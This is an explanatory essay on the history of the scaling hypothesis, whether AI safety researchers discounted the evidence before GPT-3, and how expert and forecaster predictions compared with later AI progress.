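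The document's exact date is unclear. Amodei dates the hypothesis to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He also said that Richard Sutton published "The Bitter Lesson", a well-known essay with a similar argument, a couple of years later. The essay appeared in March 2019, which fits 2017 better. When he mentioned GPT-1, he may have been thinking of its development inside OpenAI, which he also places in 2017. Both dates are before the scaling laws paper, but the difference matters if the document is used as evidence of what he believed before GPT-1's results.

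He has also described his early confidence in different ways. He told Patel in 2023 that his view had formed by 2017. In 2026 he said that when he first saw scaling in 2019, he "wasn't sure" and gave it perhaps a 50% chance. These accounts are compatible if he was already convinced that larger models would keep improving, but unsure whether they would ever match human experts at almost everything. People who read only the first account could easily overestimate how certain he was.

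GPT-1 had persuaded Dario Amodei that language was especially promising, because a small amount of extra training could turn a model that predicted text into one that did other tasks. He thought this made it "halfway to everywhere". GPT-2 then needed no extra training, only examples in its prompt. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he recalled giving it five English sentences with French translations, followed by a sixth sentence in English. GPT-2 translated the sixth, though hardly better than someone replacing each word from a dictionary. Some people considered it a bad translation program, but Amodei and his colleagues saw a new ability in a model they could make much larger.

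### Some of the strongest believers worked on safety

Amodei was leading safety research while he was forming these views. TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced him that November as the leader of OpenAI's safety research team, and he had already been lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some AI safety researchers were also building AI, so it is wrong to say that safety researchers as a group failed to see what people building AI could see.

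He was not the only one. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), Wiblin recommended a new safety paper on training AI from human preferences. Its six authors included Amodei, Legg, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, lead author of DeepMind's 2018 safety agenda. Tom Brown, another author, later became lead author of the GPT-3 paper.

Belief in scaling may even have made Amodei more interested in safety. Jack Clark, a close colleague at OpenAI, told Big Technology that Amodei looked at the technology and "assumed it would work". Clark thought anyone who expected AI to become as smart as a person would have to worry about safety.

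Yet Amodei didn't use scaling to justify his safety agenda. The notes in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), made that July, help explain why. He thought the most valuable safety research also helped with current problems, and that people could do it the same way as other machine learning research. Someone who agreed could work on safety without first accepting a forecast about AGI. This made the research easier to recommend to skeptics, but also meant his safety work gave readers little reason to learn about scaling.

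Safety research could be an unattractive career even inside a company that expected AGI. Legg recalled that DeepMind's first safety hire, around 2013, agreed to work on safety only part-time. The researcher had already published on AGI safety, but he feared that giving up his other AI research would hurt his career.

### What did the early believers have that others lacked?

Amodei and Sutskever had seen scaling improve results in several unrelated projects, and they could change a model's size and see the effect themselves. Someone reading published papers would have found it much harder to compare speech recognition, robotics and Dota, especially since companies often publish only their finished systems.

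But access to large computers does not fully explain their belief. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. If having many chips had been enough to convince people, Google's researchers should have been the first to bet on GPT-3.

Writing as an outsider in 2020, Branwen thought that Google's laboratories had the people, money and hardware to bet on scaling but lacked the conviction. Branwen described Google Brain as too focused on practical, short-term projects. In Branwen's reading, DeepMind held the weak form of the scaling hypothesis. It would expect a human-level system to be mostly a larger version of an AI with the general abilities of a rat, if it could build one. It would spend heavily on scaling a design such as AlphaZero once that design had solved a hard problem,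 but it would not risk the whole company on one idea.

Branwen thought this description applied particularly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. He was unsure what Legg thought by then. Elsewhere he listed Legg with Moravec, Sutskever and Amodei among the few who had expected deep learning to go so far. Branwen also noted that nobody had announced a comparable model five months after GPT-3, but this was weak evidence about what laboratories were doing privately. DeepMind did not describe Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, until December 2021.

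Amodei had a simpler explanation, though he admitted he did not really know. He thought most researchers focused on the problem in front of them. If a robot did not have enough data to learn a task, they concluded that scaling did not work for robots and looked for another method. Postdoctoral researchers also needed new ideas to build their careers, while Amodei's job at Baidu rewarded him for improving a system by any means.

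### Did secrecy keep the idea from spreading?

Secrecy hid how seriously OpenAI took scaling, but it did not hide most of the evidence. Outsiders could not read Amodei's document or Sutskever's emails at the time. In one email, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Some of Amodei's colleagues thought he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret.

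Spending plans were probably the most important thing AI safety researchers missed. When Ryan Carey tried to work out in 2018 how long companies could afford larger training runs, he had no way of knowing that Sutskever had already discussed in emails buying up to $10 billion of hardware to build AGI. People who thought nobody would pay to continue the trend might have changed their minds if they had seen those emails.

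Legg's forecast had been on a public blog since 2009. OpenAI published its estimate of the growth in training compute in May 2018, and Amodei discussed it in a public interview the next month. Listeners to the introduction of Software Engineering Daily's *OpenAI* (2018) heard that models tend to improve with more data and computing power, by amounts that vary by task. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020.

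There is little direct evidence that believers kept quiet for fear of speeding up AI. Sutskever also wanted an "overwhelming hardware advantage" over competitors, which would have been a commercial reason for secrecy. Legg had noticed in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided mentioning AGI in their papers because they feared other academics would think they were cranks.

### Nobody is known to have predicted GPT-3's abilities

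The early believers were right that larger models would become much more capable, but they did not predict which abilities would appear or when. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted this quantitatively. Legg had forecast a date for AGI, and Sutskever had expected AGI to come from competing programs.

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei compared predicting a particular ability to predicting the weather on a given day. He was surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, because most people thought such models could not reason at all.

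After seeing GPT-3, he thought it had already learned much of "the essence of language", and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making the model larger. He expected scaling to keep working, but even he underestimated how much more a larger language model could learn.

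## Was discounting the evidence a reasonable mistake?

Discounting the evidence was mostly reasonable as a forecast. Machine learning researchers knew the technology better than most safety researchers did, and on average they expected human-level AI to take decades. It was less reasonable to leave large neural networks out of a research plan on that basis, because even a modest chance that scaling would work justified preparing for it.

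### What other people expected before GPT-3

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a May and June 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, which Critch and Krueger later relied on. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. But when the question was about automating every occupation, which is logically much the same thing, the 50% forecast was 122 years. Of the researchers asked how much they had thought about the subject, a third said only a little or very little.

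*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) described a similar survey from the autumn of 2019, about seven months after GPT-2. The overall forecast for human-level AI had hardly moved. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, the date by which they gave it a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though a group that small could have shifted by chance. But researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034 instead of 2059, possibly because of transformers. They had noticed the progress in language but did not treat it as progress toward human-level AI.

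In May 2016, Open Philanthropy published its own estimate of when AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave at least a 10% chance that such "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. Writing a year and a half before the Baidu study, he found "little to go on" in extrapolating trends, and mainly considered when affordable computers would match the brain. He relied more on long conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He thought that deep learning plus one to three more breakthroughs of similar importance might be enough for transformative AI.

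The forecasting site Metaculus has a small sample of predictions from just before GPT-3. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and asks about a single system that can do several specific things, such as solve the mathematics section of a college entrance test and explore all of Montezuma's Revenge. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* puts the early forecast at 2050, when only about 20 people had answered. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* puts it at 2055. Both dates were late for such an easy target, since the site's criteria, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

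| Who | When | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2061 |
| Machine learning researchers (Zhang and colleagues) | 2019 | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than a typical paid worker | 50% by 2060 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2020 | A "weakly general" AI system | 50% by 2050 or 2055 |
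| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| MIRI's researchers | 2017 | AGI | Medium-to-high chance of none by 2035 |
| Legg | 2009 | AGI | Mean estimate of 2028 |

There seems to be no survey of safety researchers from those years, so any comparison depends on a few documents. These suggest that the safety field did slightly better than the others. Legg, Christiano and Karnofsky all took seriously the possibility of AGI or something like it within 20 years, and progress since then has favored early dates. But the gap is small. Karnofsky gave a minimum probability, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance of a more demanding kind of AI within only nine years.

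Safety researchers and machine learning researchers were also not independent groups. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute helped run the 2016 survey, and safety researchers then used its results. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) drew its dates for AGI from three such surveys and from Ray Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, which he extrapolated from technology trends. Safety researchers who took their dates from machine learning researchers were unlikely to be much more accurate than those researchers.

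### Where the 2016 survey went wrong

The survey also asked about 32 narrower achievements, and several of those forecasts can already be checked. The dates in the third column come from a 2023 article by Alexander.

| Achievement | Median forecast in 2016 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
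| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander considered the survey remarkably accurate overall, but some of the forecast dates he used differ from those in the original paper. For example, he gives 2023 for the essay, which would have made that forecast exactly right. By the paper's figures, the researchers' forecasts were about three or four years too late for coding and writing, and too early for laundry and Angry Birds. Attention to scaling might have helped with the coding and writing forecasts, since text was much easier to collect in bulk than examples of folding laundry.

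Mathematics was a much bigger miss. The researchers did not expect AI to routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals until about 2059.

### Forecasters kept making the same mistake

People kept underestimating AI progress long after the scaling laws became famous. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, though anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

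In late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow.

Todd was more optimistic than most but still made large errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score passed that within months and reached 94% by September 2026. He says he erred because he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he had not fully appreciated that on a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as 10% to 20%.

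The first of those reasons closely resembles the expectation before GPT-3 that the curves would soon bend. If someone with Todd's interest in the subject could make this mistake in 2025, it is hard to blame the earlier mistake on something peculiar to safety researchers in 2018. But a common mistake can still be a bad one, and 18 months of very fast progress will make the judgment of whoever was most optimistic at the start look better than it was.

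### How far should the scaling papers have moved anyone?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work this out. The numbers here are invented to show the reasoning. Suppose a researcher gives the scaling hypothesis a 10% chance, then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. This factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

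A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. The researcher has learned a lot but should still think the hypothesis is probably false.

| Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 30 | 77% |

Whether someone was unreasonable to remain doubtful depends mostly on the likelihood ratio, and two careful people could disagree about it. For example, two readers might both start out giving the scaling hypothesis a 10% chance of being true. Both think that if it is true, there is a 90% chance that loss will fall smoothly over a very wide range of compute, but they disagree about how likely that is if the hypothesis is false.

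The first reader expects the curves to bend if the hypothesis is false, and gives smooth curves only a 30% chance in that case. Smooth curves have a 90% chance if the hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. By January 2020, after reading the Baidu, MIT and OpenAI papers, this reader should have given the hypothesis a probability of about 25%.

The second reader expects loss to fall smoothly anyway, but doubts that predicting text well amounts to general intelligence. If this reader puts the chance of smooth curves at 75% even when the hypothesis is false, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, and the probability of the hypothesis rises only to about 12%.

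The reader who had trusted the curves less should therefore have changed their mind more. The second reader could accept every scaling law and still hardly change their mind. For that reader, the more important evidence was GPT-2's ability to attempt tasks it had not been trained for. If both readers thought this ability was twice as likely if the scaling hypothesis was true than if it was false, the first should have ended up 40% confident in the hypothesis and the second 21%.

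Each reader could also have made arithmetic mistakes. Someone who treated the three papers as independent, and multiplied by three for each, would have reached 75%. That is too high because the papers measured much the same regularity, so the later ones were less surprising after the first. The disappointing results from Turing-NLG and similar models could have caused the opposite error. If the first reader had thought these results were half as likely under the scaling hypothesis as without it, their estimate would have fallen from 25% to 14%, although models trained so differently were poor evidence either way.

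These numbers made the scaling hypothesis hard to ignore in January 2020, though not an obvious favorite. Christiano had guessed that an hour of safety research was worth perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. If early arrival had a 10% chance, it would contribute 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected value of that hour, and later arrival would contribute 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. By his guess, then, a 10% chance of early arrival deserved about half of a researcher's attention.

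### Who deserves credit?

In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 and 2018, published the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that each impressive new model made many people more worried about AI, although anyone could have predicted that models would improve. He argued that people who expect to be more worried later should be more worried already.

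The argument follows from the rule that a rational person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Suppose the current probability is *p*, and there is a chance *q* that it will later be at least *k* times as high. Then

*q* × *k* × *p* ≤ *p*, so *q* ≤ 1/*k*.

Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. The first reader in the example follows this rule. Before that reader sees the papers, their probability has a 36% chance of rising to 25% and a 64% chance of falling to about 1.6%, which averages to 10%.

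One large change of mind is therefore not a sign of an earlier error. Carlsmith does call a long series of changes in the same direction a red flag, though he allows exceptions. For example, someone may think that a danger is small overall, that it depends on AGI arriving first, and that AGI will probably arrive. That person can expect to grow more worried as AGI approaches, up to a limit. A reader of the essay added that economists have found similar predictable changes in financial markets' expectations about interest rates.

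Carlsmith also described how someone can accept an argument without acting on it. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and soon found the case strong enough to take seriously, but it felt unreal to him. Many people he met when he began working on the subject were in the same position. At the time, he took this feeling as a sign that the argument might be wrong, but he later gave such feelings less weight. His essay is mainly about danger, not scaling, but a person could easily have accepted the evidence of a learning curve without acting on it.

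He gave credit to people who had done better. He wrote that scaling laws had existed since 2017, or at least 2020, and that he knew people "who really saw it; who really bet." One reader replied that the public evidence had also been consistent with long timelines, citing the argument that soaring training costs would end in an AI winter. Another agreed this had been a good point at the time, but said the people who predicted short timelines were right and deserved the credit. The first reader accepted this, and saw little sense in giving people credit for being "wrong for legible reasons".

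That is fair if credit means trusting someone's next forecast more. But when a forecaster states their reasons clearly, other people can find the step that failed, and they learn much more than they would from a correct forecast that was never explained. In the AI-winter argument, the failed step was the doubling time, which anyone could correct.

A harsher critic accused MIRI and LessWrong of groupthink against neural networks. Defenders often reply that MIRI only thought other kinds of AI would be safer. The critic answered that this hardly helps if no other kind ever had a chance of working. Someone who had expected scaling to succeed asked for a quotation in which Yudkowsky said neural networks would not work. This person had always understood him to believe that they might work someday and would be dangerous. They credited their correct prediction to following deep learning papers much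 more closely, and did not claim to be less prone to groupthink than others.

The critic then explained that the complaint was about people who took their views on AI from LessWrong's founding essays instead of current research. This charge is more plausible than hostility and fits Cannell's 2015 complaint. But it cannot explain why the researchers in the 2016 and 2019 surveys, who wrote the current research, also expected human-level AI to take decades.

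A journalist made the opposite case in 2026. In 2015 he had attended a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and had criticized their growing interest in AI. He now wrote that he had been plainly wrong, and that they had been right that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously, even though they had to rely on abstract reasoning before the transformer existed. He had assumed that universities, insurers and banks would be preparing for the danger if it were real, and he concluded that such institutions are worse at prediction than he had thought.

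He now works for the grantmaker once called Open Philanthropy, so he is not a neutral judge, though he was criticizing his own record. His argument is also compatible with the view that safety researchers neglected scaling, because he praised them for being open to the idea that AI could become hugely important, and they could have been open to that without studying learning curves. One reader accepted that they had been right about AI's progress but doubted that their work had made AI safer.

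### Hindsight and the believers nobody remembers

People's memories of what they had expected changed within months of GPT-3. Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that OpenAI's paper appeared in May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing". Half a year later it had won a best paper award, and researchers were rushing to explain that they had predicted it all along. By 2022 many considered it boringly obvious that larger models would be better. Documents from 2019 are therefore much better evidence of what people thought then than interviews conducted today, because anyone interviewed now has had years to absorb the later view.

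Survivorship bias is a harder problem. Suppose ten technologies have equally smooth curves, and each has a hundred confident believers. If only one curve continues, its hundred believers look prescient, though they may have reasoned no better than the other 900, whose reasoning hardly anyone examines.

Branwen's own record includes some of the forgotten cases. Branwen was once very interested in programs that search automatically for better network designs, another way of turning computing power into progress. Almost all of that work turned out to be a waste compared with enlarging a standard model. Other researchers had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, before they had the data and computing power to make it work, so small adjustments to older designs worked better at the time.

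In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was a substantial chance that he and his colleagues would have believed the overconfident AI forecasts made before the mid-1970s. But he found little sign of similar overconfidence among researchers since then, so he did not think the history justified dismissing new forecasts.

Smooth trends are also usually real. Grace and colleagues noted that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been impressively regular, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. That was a good reason to expect loss to keep falling for a while, but not to expect the trend to end in AGI.

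### What the neglect cost

Safety researchers did very little work on language models before 2020, and none of the five research agendas used one as its main example. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI did train GPT-2 to produce text that people preferred.

Safety researchers could not have started working on language models much sooner than they did, because GPT-1 appeared in June 2018 and OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. The field therefore lost perhaps two years of this work, at a time when it had few researchers. MIRI probably lost more, since it put much of its effort from 2017 to 2020 into replacing gradient descent.

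More attention to scaling could also have done harm. If safety researchers had publicized the trend in 2018, other companies might have begun building large models earlier. One participant in the discussion of the journalist's essay suggested that early work on AI safety may already have hastened the race between AI companies by interesting the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI in AGI.

Research changed quickly after GPT-3, though not always because of it. Within seven months, MIRI's leaders had lost hope in its main project. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Yet in 2022, Branwen still considered scaling a minority view among deep learning researchers.

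Forecasts moved less steadily. According to Alexander, the Metaculus date for weakly general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, after Google's PaLM model showed that the scaling trend had continued. One forecaster explained, "Even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty." Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2052 in her 2020 report to 2040 in 2022, partly because the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

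Machine learning researchers were slower to change. In the summer of 2022, Grace asked them the 2016 questions again. They expected five of the achievements in the survey to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached those five about three months after the survey closed.
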